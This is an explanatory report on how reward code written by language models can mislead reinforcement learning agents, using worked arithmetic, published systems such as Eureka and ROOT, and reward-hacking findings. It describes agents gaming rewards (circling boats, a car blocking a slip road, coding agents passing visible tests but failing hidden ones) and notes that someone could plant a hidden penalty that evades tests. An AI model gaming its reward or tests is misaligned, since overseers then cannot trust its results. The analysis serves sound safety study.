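# Safety of reward functions written by language models

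## What reward code is and how language models came to write it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulator, a game or the real world, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and a reward function written as an ordinary program is reward code. People used to write reward code by hand, but since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write it. A reward function written this way is called a generated reward.

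If a generated reward contains a penalty nobody asked for, or a constant that is off by a factor of ten, the agent learns from that error during training as readily as from the rest of the code.

### A robot, a key and a door

Picture a robot in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door. The robot should fetch the key and open the door. At every step its program receives a description of the situation (where it stands, where the key and the door are, whether it holds the key) and picks an action, such as turning left or closing the gripper. The rule that leads from situation to action is the robot's policy. At first the policy is close to random. Here is some reward code that could train it:

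```python
def reward(robot, key, door):
    target = door if robot.holds_key else key
    r = -0.01 * distance(robot, target)
    r += 1.0 * robot.just_took_key + 10.0 * door.just_opened
    return r
```

The robot loses a little reward at each step for being far from whatever it needs next, and gains 1 for taking the key and 10 for opening the door.

Training does not look at one step at a time. It tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma, a number below 1) once for every step it lies in the future:

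G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 and the distance term ignored, a robot that takes the key at step 10 and opens the door at step 30 has a return of 0.99¹⁰ × 1 + 0.99³⁰ × 10, or about 8.3. If it opens the door at step 60 instead, the return falls to about 6.4. So the robot learns to open the door sooner, although the code has no term for speed.

The distance term and the point for the key are extra rewards for intermediate progress. Such rewards are called shaping, and they make learning much faster. If the code gave 10 points for an open door and nothing else, a robot moving at random would almost never pick up a key, carry it across a room and unlock a door, so nearly every attempt would earn zero and the robot would have almost nothing to learn from. Shaping rewards are also the part of the code that nobody asked for. A reader cannot tell from the code why the distance term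 uses 0.01 per unit, or whether the distance is in metres. Programmers call such a number a "magic constant"; this report uses the term unexplained constant.

These choices matter a good deal because the reward is usually what changes from one task to the next, while the training settings stay fixed. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the reward entirely determines the behaviour the agent learns, because it is the only part of the objective specific to the task. That is a little too strong, since the same reward can give quite different results under different training settings.

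### The first generation loops

Writing rewards by hand is slow, and people are not very good at it. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were not as good as they could be. An alternative was to learn the reward from human demonstrations or preferences, but that takes a lot of data and produces a neural network rather than a program.

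Language to Rewards (Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave language models a narrow version of the job. One model fills in a template that describes a motion in words, and a second turns that description into calls to reward functions that people have already written, choosing the targets. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the reward here as the interface between the language model and a motion controller, which works out the movements. Ma and colleagues rebuilt the method for their own tests. Their printed example for a running humanoid has three lines, which set the torso height to 1.1, the speed to 3.6 and the angle to the target to zero. The method did about as well as human experts on simple tasks and far worse on complicated ones. On the humanoid it scored 0.0, on a scale where 0 means no better than training on the bare measure of success and 1 means as good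 as the experts' reward.

Their own system, Eureka, has no template. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, writes the whole reward function. The loop goes like this:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent can observe, and puts it into a prompt together with a short task description, such as "To open the cabinet door".
2. GPT-4 writes 16 separate reward functions. The prompt tells it to return the total reward and also each component of the total. It suggests passing components through an exponential, and requires a named "temperature" constant for every component treated this way, so the instructions themselves add constants to the code.
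3. Each candidate that runs without an error trains one agent from scratch in simulation.
4. A separate measure of success, the task score (Ma and colleagues call it the fitness function), ranks the trained agents. For the cabinet it is 1 when the door has opened past a fixed point and 0 otherwise. For the humanoid it is the ground gained.
5. The best candidate goes back to GPT-4 with a text summary of its training: the values of every reward component and of the task score at intervals. The prompt advises rewriting the whole function if success stays near zero, rescaling, rewriting or dropping a component whose value hardly moves, and shrinking one that dwarfs the others.
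6. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the process repeats for five rounds.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the whole loop five times, generating up to 400 reward functions, and selected the one with the highest task score.

The process involves two optimisations, one inside the other. The inner one trains an agent to maximise the reward that the code computes. The outer one searches for reward code that produces an agent with a high task score. The outer search selects code by that score alone, regardless of what the code contains.

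Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to the abstract, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The detailed results show that the 83% includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks of one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. If anything, the comparison favoured the human rewards, because Ma and colleagues kept training settings that other people had tuned for those rewards. Without feedback on individual reward components, the average normalised score on the first benchmark fell by 28.6%.

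Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively yet scored much better. An expert's idea of a sensible reward is therefore a poor guide to what the loop will produce. The task score also did not capture everything people care about. In one experiment, a person replaced the automatic summary with plain comments on how the humanoid ran. The resulting agent was a bit slower and so had a worse task score, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the original.

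*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system built around such comments. GPT-4 receives the environment as a set of short Python class definitions and writes a shaped reward. A program runs the code and returns any error message to the model until the errors stop, which cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better. Users can then watch a video of the trained agent and ask for changes. In one example, the instruction was to make a four-legged "ant" lie down. The first agent's orientation was not the one the user had in mind, and one sentence of feedback fixed it.

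### What newer systems do differently

Eureka still needs a person to write the task score. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed that step. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the robot and the goal. A language model proposes ways to measure success, then writes code to compute those measures and rank the candidate reward functions. It does this three times, and the system chooses the best reward function by a vote among the three resulting analysers.

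Over ten runs on five tasks, the best LEARN-Opt reward was comparable to Eureka's best or better. But on every task, the average final reward from each system did worse than the reward that came with the simulator. Restoring a human-written measure made LEARN-Opt more reliable. On the ant task, it raised the average forward speed from 6.27 to 8.12, compared with 7.04 for the simulator's own reward. LEARN-Opt can therefore work without the human measure, but less reliably, and removing that measure also removes the last part of the loop that a person wrote independently of the model.

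Other systems changed the feedback that the loop uses. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes the rewards, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watches videos of the trained robot and describes what is wrong. The system keeps every attempt in a tree so that it can go back to an earlier reward if a revision makes things worse. The paper motivates the system with an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. A robot dog instructed to trot may push itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, yet still earn a high reward for moving forward.

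When the same language model wrote the code, ROOT scored 86.8% on an independent measure of trotting, compared with 79.6% for Eureka. People saw a smaller gain, preferring ROOT's behaviour in 51 to 63% of paired comparisons. Different evaluations also do not always rank the methods the same way. On a task where the ant had to crawl sideways like a crab, a video model rated ROOT highest, but Text2Reward scored clearly higher on the measure based on foot contacts.

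MLREF, the system of Liu and colleagues, treats a reward as a weighted sum of named parts and keeps the good parts in a pool for reuse. The weights come partly from the language model and partly from how closely each part's reward tracks the task score during training. If no new version comes close to the best score so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool. It beat the earlier methods by 25.2% on locomotion tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks. Parts with names and written specifications should be easier to inspect than one long function, but a faulty part that happens to score well can persist from round to round, with a weight that nobody chose directly.

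The practice has also spread beyond robots. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) applies it to sending data through satellites. One model designs the reward, another turns it into code, and the process repeats until the network delivers useful data at a target rate.

### Graders for training language models

Developers now train language models themselves with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug or finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website, and a grader (also called a verifier) scores the attempt. The grader is often a program, which makes it reward code, but it gives a score at the end of the attempt rather than at each step.

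Language models write many of these graders too. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a language model generates the tasks, builds the environment (about 2,000 lines of code on average) and writes a Python function for each task that compares the database before and after the attempt. A second model then uses the function's output to determine the reward. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), model-written programs directly return a pass-or-fail reward, with no manual annotation.

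Reward code written by language models is now common in published research. *AutoGym* (September 2026) cites four systems from 2025 and 2026 that generate whole tool-using environments for training, and adds another. There is no good figure for the leading companies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments, but do not report what share of graders models write. One researcher at a laboratory complained to them that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people let a model write it and hardly look at the result.

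### What the pipelines check

The standard checks on reward code mainly test whether it runs, returns the right type of value and raises the score. Before training, LEARN-Opt tests each reward function for "successful execution, output shape/type checking". Text2Reward reruns the code until it raises no errors. ROOT validates the program and makes a limited number of repairs. After training, the check is the score or a model's assessment of a video.

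The five lines for the robot and the key would pass all of these checks. They would probably still pass if 0.01 were changed to 0.02, or if a sixth line slightly penalized the robot for entering the left half of the room, as long as the robot still opened the door.

Graders get similar treatment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a June 2026 survey, names program execution and unit tests as a common way to establish that a generated environment is correct. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model writes the task, a solution and the tests together, and the task enters training only if the solution earns full marks. This catches a grader that rejects the model's own right answer (a false negative), but it is much less effective against false positives, since a grader that accepted every answer would meet the same condition. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found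 that only 48.6% of the tasks in raw model-generated web environments could be carried out. Simple rule-based checks removed structural errors but missed workflow defects that made a task impossible.

No step in the reward loops described above requires a person to read the code. When people take part, they mostly look at behaviour. The users who gave feedback to Text2Reward saw the video and the learning curve but not the code, and Xie and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets people without programming skills contribute. *ENPIRE* (2026), a system for training real robots, is a partial exception because its coding agents build the automatic verification, then refine it according to human assessment before the robots start to learn from it. It treats that human work as a one-time task.

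### Where faults come from, and the case for code

Reward code can be faulty because it leaves something out or because it contains a mistake. The key-and-door code leaves something out. It gives a point whenever the robot takes the key but doesn't account for the robot dropping it, so the robot can drop the key and take it again for another point. An example of a mistake is code that assumes distances are in metres when the simulator measures them in centimetres, which makes the distance term a hundred times too strong. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) lists both problems among the limits of model-written rewards, noting that the models omit critical details and hallucinate.

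A flaw in reward code may also be deliberate. A developer, a supplier, or a person who has tampered with the language model could arrange for the code to include a term that lowers the reward for some behaviour, without telling the people who will use it. A hidden penalty like this can also arise by accident, when a model adds it and no one checks. The line of code may be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better prompts and more tests should reduce omissions and mistakes, whereas someone who knows the tests can write a penalty that passes them.

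Generated code is arguably still an improvement on the main alternative, a neural network trained on human preferences. A reader can find the line of code that penalises the left half of the room, but can't do the same in a neural network. Xie and colleagues chose code for this reason. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, likewise describe programs as things that people can read, trace and repair. Generated rewards may even be easier to follow than human ones. Ma and colleagues found that the experts' code was often less readable, and removed its surplus variables before showing it to GPT-4.

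The argument holds for reward functions like Eureka's. The loop produces hundreds of candidates, but only the winner matters, and it may be only a few dozen lines long. Even so, some of the winners that Ma and colleagues printed contain visible faults. The argument is weaker for graders, because there are thousands of them, inside environments of 2,000 lines each. It also depends on somebody reading the code and noticing its faults, which people do less reliably than one might hope.

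## How constants, thresholds and penalties change what an agent learns

Anyone who reads reward code still has to tell the harmless numbers from the harmful ones. Simple arithmetic is enough to find many faults: add up the discounted rewards for each of two possible behaviours and compare the totals. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour with the larger total, even if the designer intended the other. The figures for the robot, the key and the door are invented, and γ is 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

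### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer uses a potential, written Φ (phi), which is a function that assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one the closer the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

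F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent earns something when the potential rises and pays when it falls. Now add these rewards up along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to sₙ, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later intermediate terms cancel in the same way, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode (one attempt from start to finish) can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

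The condition on terminal states is easy to get wrong in code. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) states it for all terminal states, including bad ones. If the code leaves a potential of 5 in the state where the robot has fallen down a stairwell next to the door, falling at step 20 earns a bonus of 0.99²⁰ × 5, or about 4.1.

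This cancelling removes the robot's incentive to keep dropping its key and taking it again. If each pickup earns a point, taking and dropping the key on alternate steps earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which approaches 50, while opening the door earns at most 10. With a potential of 1 for holding the key and 0 otherwise, taking the key earns 0.99 and dropping it on the next step earns −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the loop earns nothing in total.

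Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary. Unless the designer knows something more about the environment, any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy. Other bonuses aren't always harmful, but they lack this guarantee, and language models seldom write rewards that have it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write rewards for small grid worlds, and they note that nothing required these rewards to take the potential form. Some penalized standing still. Even a milestone bonus that the code gives only once can change which route is best. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the robot can walk straight there in 20 steps, for a discounted return of 0.82. If the code adds a one-time bonus of 0.5 for a key the robot doesn't need, the robot does better by fetching the key at step 30 and reaching the goal at step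 60, for a return of 0.37 + 0.55 = 0.92.

Another common bonus rewards an agent for getting closer to the goal without penalising it for moving away. It resembles a potential-based bonus with the negative terms removed, and those terms are what cancel the gain from moving back and forth. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested it on agents that had to find the one opening in a wall, or in a strip of lava, on a nine-by-nine grid. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns a bonus of up to 0.118 per cycle. Repeated for ever, this gives a discounted return of up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, while the reward for the task itself is at most 1. None of their 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. With the same distance measure in potential form, agents on the wall task finished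 at 97% success.

Reward functions written by humans usually lack the theorem's guarantee too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping terms. A missing guarantee is therefore not enough reason to reject generated code, and a reader has to check each term individually.

### Small amounts at every step

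If an agent collects a bonus b at every step, the bonus's total discounted value is b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With b = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, that is 2.0. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent gets twice as much by never reaching it. This is called reward flooding. Wang and colleagues saw an agent walk in circles because of a generated bonus of exactly this size.

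Delaying the goal by one step earns the agent another bonus b of 0.02 but reduces the goal's discounted value by 1%, because the agent reaches it one step later. Waiting therefore gives a higher return whenever b is larger than (1 − γ) times the goal reward, which is 0.01 here, and the same is true at the next step. If the episode has a time limit, the best policy is to wait until the last moment and then open the door.

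Whether a bonus of 0.02 per step does harm depends on the discount factor γ, which is usually in the training settings and not in the reward code, so a reviewer can't judge the bonus from the reward function alone. At γ = 0.95, the bonus is worth at most 0.4 in total and does no harm, but at γ = 0.999 it can be worth up to 20.

The best-known case predates reward functions written by language models. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes those points as a shaping reward that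 changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based.

A penalty at every step has the opposite effect, since it makes ending the episode attractive, by whatever means. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a robot that takes 200 steps to reach the door accumulates a discounted penalty of 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 8.7. The 10 points for reaching the door at step 200 are worth only 1.3 at the start, so its total is −7.3. If a crash carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode, the robot gets a better total by crashing at once. A robot that needs just 100 steps ends with −2.7 and should finish the job. Crashing becomes the better option at about 138 steps, so the same code could train a robot to reach the door in a small room but to crash immediately in a large building.

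*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes a wolf-and-sheep game that went viral in China. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. A failed chase of more than ten seconds therefore lost more points than hitting a rock. A wolf that could not yet hunt scored better by running into the rock, and it learned to do so. This was never the best policy available, because a competent wolf scores far more by hunting. One of the designers attributed the result mainly to too little training, and with more training the wolf did learn to catch sheep.

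### How much risk a gain is worth

Reward code that contains both a gain and a crash penalty determines how much crash risk is worth taking for the gain, whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.2 to the reward and a crash subtracts 10. Taking the shortcut increases expected reward whenever the probability of a crash is below 2%, because 0.2 is then more than 10 times that probability. A robot that takes a hundred such shortcuts, each with a crash risk just under 2%, has about an 87% chance of crashing at least once.

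The acceptable crash risk also depends on how much reward the robot could still have earned. If a crash ends the episode and the robot would otherwise have expected another 10 points, it loses 20 points in total instead of 10, and the acceptable risk halves to 1%. The same penalty therefore deters crashes less near the end of an episode, when less future reward remains.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turn this into a check on rewards for self-driving cars. They compute the return G of a successful trip, of a crash and of a car that stays parked, and solve for the probability p at which driving and parking come out equal:

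G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

They then convert p, the probability of completing the trip at which driving and parking have equal expected reward, into a distance per crash, counting a crash as half a trip: (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of the trip. With invented rewards of 0.2 for completing a one-kilometre trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for parking, p is 0.98, which gives one crash every 50.5 kilometres. Someone who finds these reward values reasonable will probably object to that crash rate. Under some published driving rewards they checked, driving still scores better than parking at far higher crash rates.

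Setting the crash penalty too high can teach an agent to avoid the task. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a walking robot trained from scratch tends to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams, because standing still avoids a fall. A reward for matching the commanded speed did not overcome this by itself, and the robot never crossed.

### Thresholds

A reward function might return 1 when a robot's gripper is within 5 centimetres of a key and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same at 50 centimetres as at 10, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that 10 is better. Moving from 5.1 to 4.9 centimetres raises the reward from 0 to 1, but moving closer adds nothing. If the code also penalises movement, as robot rewards often do, the best policy stops at 4.9 centimetres, where the gripper may not be able to close on the key.

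Penalties with a cut-off also teach an agent to stay close to the threshold, just outside the penalised range. If a robot loses a point for every step it spends within 30 centimetres of a person, and the shortest route runs past that person, the best policy in an exact simulation passes at 30.1 centimetres. A real robot using that policy, with a position that is typically off by 2 centimetres, will be inside the zone nearly half the time. The designer probably thought of 30 centimetres as the worst acceptable case, but the robot learns to pass at about that distance.

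A smooth reward function can act like a threshold even when the code contains no "if" statement. In Eureka's exponential terms, the "temperature" constant sets the range over which the reward changes noticeably. With exp(−distance/0.1) and distances in metres, a robot one metre from its target gains about 0.00008 by moving ten centimetres closer, but it gains 0.63 over the last ten centimetres. The reward is therefore nearly flat across most of the room.

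A reward threshold can also be a point in time. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that earns its task reward only for being at the target near the end of each episode, which leaves it free to choose its own route and pace. The paper also warns that a policy can learn to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulation then ends the episode and resets the robot, but a real robot would fall to the floor.

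### Units, clipping and normalisation

A term's coefficient is a poor guide to how much the term matters. A penalty of 0.1 times an angle is 0.05 for half a radian, but 2.9 if the same angle is measured in degrees. Squaring increases the effect of a change in units. If the code penalises speed squared, switching from metres to centimetres per second multiplies the penalty by 10,000. Even with the right units, a coefficient that looks negligible can produce a large penalty. If the penalty is 0.0001 times the squared torque (turning force) of each motor, twelve motors at 20 newton-metres each add up to 0.48 per step, about half of a main reward of 1.

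Further processing often changes the reward after the code returns it. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, has a setting, on by default, that uses only positive rewards. If such a rule is applied to the total for each step, it replaces any negative total with zero. For example, if walking earns 0.3 and a collision subtracts 1, the total of −0.7 becomes 0, so the collision lowers the reward by only 0.3. A second collision in the same step lowers it no further, and a collision has no effect if the robot was earning nothing to begin with. The rule makes sense because a robot that can never score below zero gains nothing by failing early. But a reader who finds a collision penalty of 1 in the reward code will overestimate its effect.

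Normalisation rescales rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, but subtracting the average can. If the average reward is 0.1 and the software subtracts it from every step, the agent faces the same step penalty of 0.1 that made crashing worthwhile, even though the reward function doesn't include one. Clipping rewards after dividing them can also change the relative sizes of large rewards. Suppose the software divides by 0.2 and then limits rewards to between −10 and 10. A door worth 10 and a crash worth −5 become 50 and −25, then 10 and −10 after clipping, so the crash now counts as much as the door.

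Because the averages and scales come from the agent's own recent behaviour, a penalty's weight can also drift during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists reward normalisation among the features of modern training that make guarantees about the best policy conditional. The review stresses that the classical theorem covers a potential that stays fixed over time.

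### Fixed penalties and hard constraints

Much of this trouble comes from expressing a limit as a price. Suppose a delivery robot may have at most 1 collision per 100 trips, and suppose it has only three policies to choose from. The slow one earns 6 with no collisions, the medium one 8 with 1, and the fast one 10 with 4. A fixed penalty λ (lambda) for each collision gives these totals:

| Policy | Collisions | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
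|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 1 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Fast | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

Only a penalty between 0.67 and 2 selects the medium policy. Outside that range, the robot either breaks the limit or is needlessly slow. If someone doubles the delivery rewards, the range moves to between 1.33 and 4, and a penalty of 1 no longer works. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) argues that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the resulting behaviour. Real rewards have many more terms. *CaT* (2024) mentions rewards with a dozen terms for walking robots, and notes that because the trained policy is a compromise among all of them, it is not guaranteed to respect any limit in every situation.

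The alternative is to state the limit and let the training procedure find the price. The procedure maximises

reward − λ × (collisions − 1)

and adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, as it goes along. When the policy has more than 1 collision λ rises, and when it has fewer λ falls, though never below zero. Start at λ = 0 and add a tenth of the excess each time. The fast policy exceeds the limit by 3, so λ climbs to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, at which point the medium policy becomes the best and λ stops moving. If the delivery rewards double, λ simply climbs further. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues for this approach in machine learning generally, partly because it stays so close to existing practice: the fixed coefficients become multipliers that adapt.

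Adjusting λ doesn't always work. If the medium policy's reward is lowered to 6.8, no value of λ selects it. The fast policy scores highest when λ is below 1 and the slow one when λ is above 1, so λ swings back and forth. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem of this kind, in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the desired policy. But the swinging is close to a solution. A robot that is fast a quarter of the time and slow otherwise averages a reward of 7 and 1 collision, which beats the medium policy. The paper's method therefore gives the policy the current λ as an extra observation, so that switching becomes part of the robot's behavior.

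A limit on the average is still a weak kind of safety, since that robot has 4 collisions per 100 trips whenever it drives fast. The limit is also a constant that a language model could get wrong. But "1 collision per 100 trips" has a unit, so a person with no training in machine learning can judge whether it is right, whereas nobody can do that for a penalty of 0.9.

### What selection by task score can remove

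A search like Eureka's does remove faults, but only those that show up in the task score.

Suppose 4 of 16 candidates contain a hidden penalty for entering the left half of the room. If some of the test rooms have the key on the left, the agents trained on those 4 fail there, score badly and drop out. If the key is always on the right, the penalty doesn't affect the score, so the winner has it with probability 4/16, the same as if the system had picked a candidate at random. More rounds don't help, and the penalty may well spread, because the language model bases the next version on the winner.

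Selection can also favour a faulty reward function. Suppose candidates are scored by how quickly their agents open the door, and 2 of the 16 leave out the penalty for hitting furniture. The agents trained on those two take shortcuts and finish sooner. If the time they save is larger than the random variation between training runs, one of the two will almost certainly be selected, even though they are only an eighth of the candidates. A bigger search makes this more likely because it is more likely to include at least one such candidate.

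A better task score narrows the gap, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it can close the gap completely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. The paper shows that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. So even a score that captures most of what people want leaves some policy that gains on the score and loses on the rest. Useful unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies, and a real search compares only a finite set, but nobody knows in advance which set that will be.

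### Stronger agents and the same fault

Whether a faulty reward does damage also depends on the agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some of the rewards gave a term the wrong weight, some used the wrong quantity to measure the right idea, and one measured traffic only near a junction. They then varied the agents, mainly by using larger neural networks. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward but did worse on the true objective, and in four of those five the change was sudden.

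In the clearest example, a self-driving car joins a motorway from a slip road. The aim was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the others a little. Networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake, but the average journey took longer because the car on the slip road was stuck there.

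More training could have a similar effect. In the Atari game, the faulty reward and the true one rose together at first and then diverged, so a short trial run would have missed the problem. A strong positive correlation between the two rewards doesn't offer much protection either, because most of the tasks had one and the agents still exploited the difference. This is a problem for systems like MLREF that give more weight to reward components that track the task score more closely. The other four faulty rewards did not cause this harm. A reward for surviving in the Atari game while shooting as little as possible improved the score, except for some agents that found a bug that halted the plane at the start.

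Later work on language models is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking became substantial at 7 billion parameters, with a rate of 48%, and rose to 65% at 14 billion, which fits the older pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) found the reverse in coding agents. Almost all of them passed the tests they could see. Even the best scored lower on hidden tests, but the drop was smaller for stronger agents. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, but under one faulty reward the signal still pointed the wrong way at 32 billion parameters.

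A model's training may affect its exploit rate more than its size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling trained with reinforcement learning, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9% for such a pair. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale, because models of different sizes also differ in many other ways.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. When the intended behaviour earns the most reward, greater ability should help. A strong coding agent, for example, can pass the visible tests by writing a good program, so it has less need to cheat. When a fault in the reward makes another behaviour earn more, greater ability mainly helps the agent find that behaviour. If the reward is average speed, for example, blocking the slip road earns more than merging, however skilled the agent is.

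### The best policy and the learned one

The arithmetic so far concerns the policy with the highest return. A learning algorithm may never find that policy, and how it learns can depend on details that the theory treats as irrelevant. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for several standard algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent initial estimates of how good its actions are. Poor estimates don't change which policy is best, but the agent has to unlearn them.

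Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect with a potential that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 where episodes end, so it was also 0 in the lava. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping cancels out and the lava is never the best choice, but an agent that is still acting almost at random can't look ahead over a whole episode. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of training episodes ended in lava when the potential used straight-line distance, compared with 23% without shaping. On a physical robot those would be real crashes, even though the reward satisfied the theorem.

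A potential based on the shortest walkable path did better, raising final success on the lava task from 76% to 93%. But when the agents had a narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with that potential never learned the easier wall task, although every unshaped run did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the failures came from a small bonus for standing still, which the formula creates far from the goal. When they reversed the bonus's sign, 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

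Training can also turn out better than theory predicts, because an agent may fail to find the bad behaviour that earns the most reward. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, smaller networks merged onto the motorway under the same reward that led larger ones to block the slip road. A calculation that reveals a bad incentive is therefore still a reason for concern after a clean training run, since a longer run or a larger network may lead the agent to exploit it.

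## Faults visible in published reward code

Some researchers print their generated reward code in full, so readers can apply the arithmetic from the robot, key and door example to real code. The papers on Eureka, Text2Reward and DrEureka also include the task text that GPT-4 received, so readers can compare what people asked for with what the model wrote. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to physical robots by adding safety instructions to the task text and letting GPT-4 choose how much the simulator's physics should vary during training.

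The faults below come from a reading of the code. None of the three papers reports that they did any harm.

### A speed penalty that shrinks with speed

Ma and colleagues illustrate Eureka's output with a reward for a simulated robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Their figure overlays a first version and its revisions, so some lines appear twice. The constant in the rotation term, for example, is 20 in one line and 30 in the next. One line adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand scores higher by keeping its fingers away. This is evidently the older line, and its replacement corrects the fault by giving more reward the closer the fingertip gets.

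The revision also added a penalty for spinning the object fast. The penalty has no older version in the figure, so the overlay leaves no doubt about what it does. With shorter names, the code amounts to this:

```python
excess = spin_speed - 0.5
penalty = exp(-5 * excess) if excess > 0 else 0
reward = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * penalty
```

The penalty is zero when the object spins at a speed below 0.5. Just above 0.5 it is almost 0.2 per step, and it then shrinks as the object spins faster. The last column of the table shows what the penalty would be if the code used 1 − exp(−5 × excess), which is probably closer to the intended behavior of GPT-4's code.

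| Spinning speed | Charge as printed | Charge with 1 − exp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

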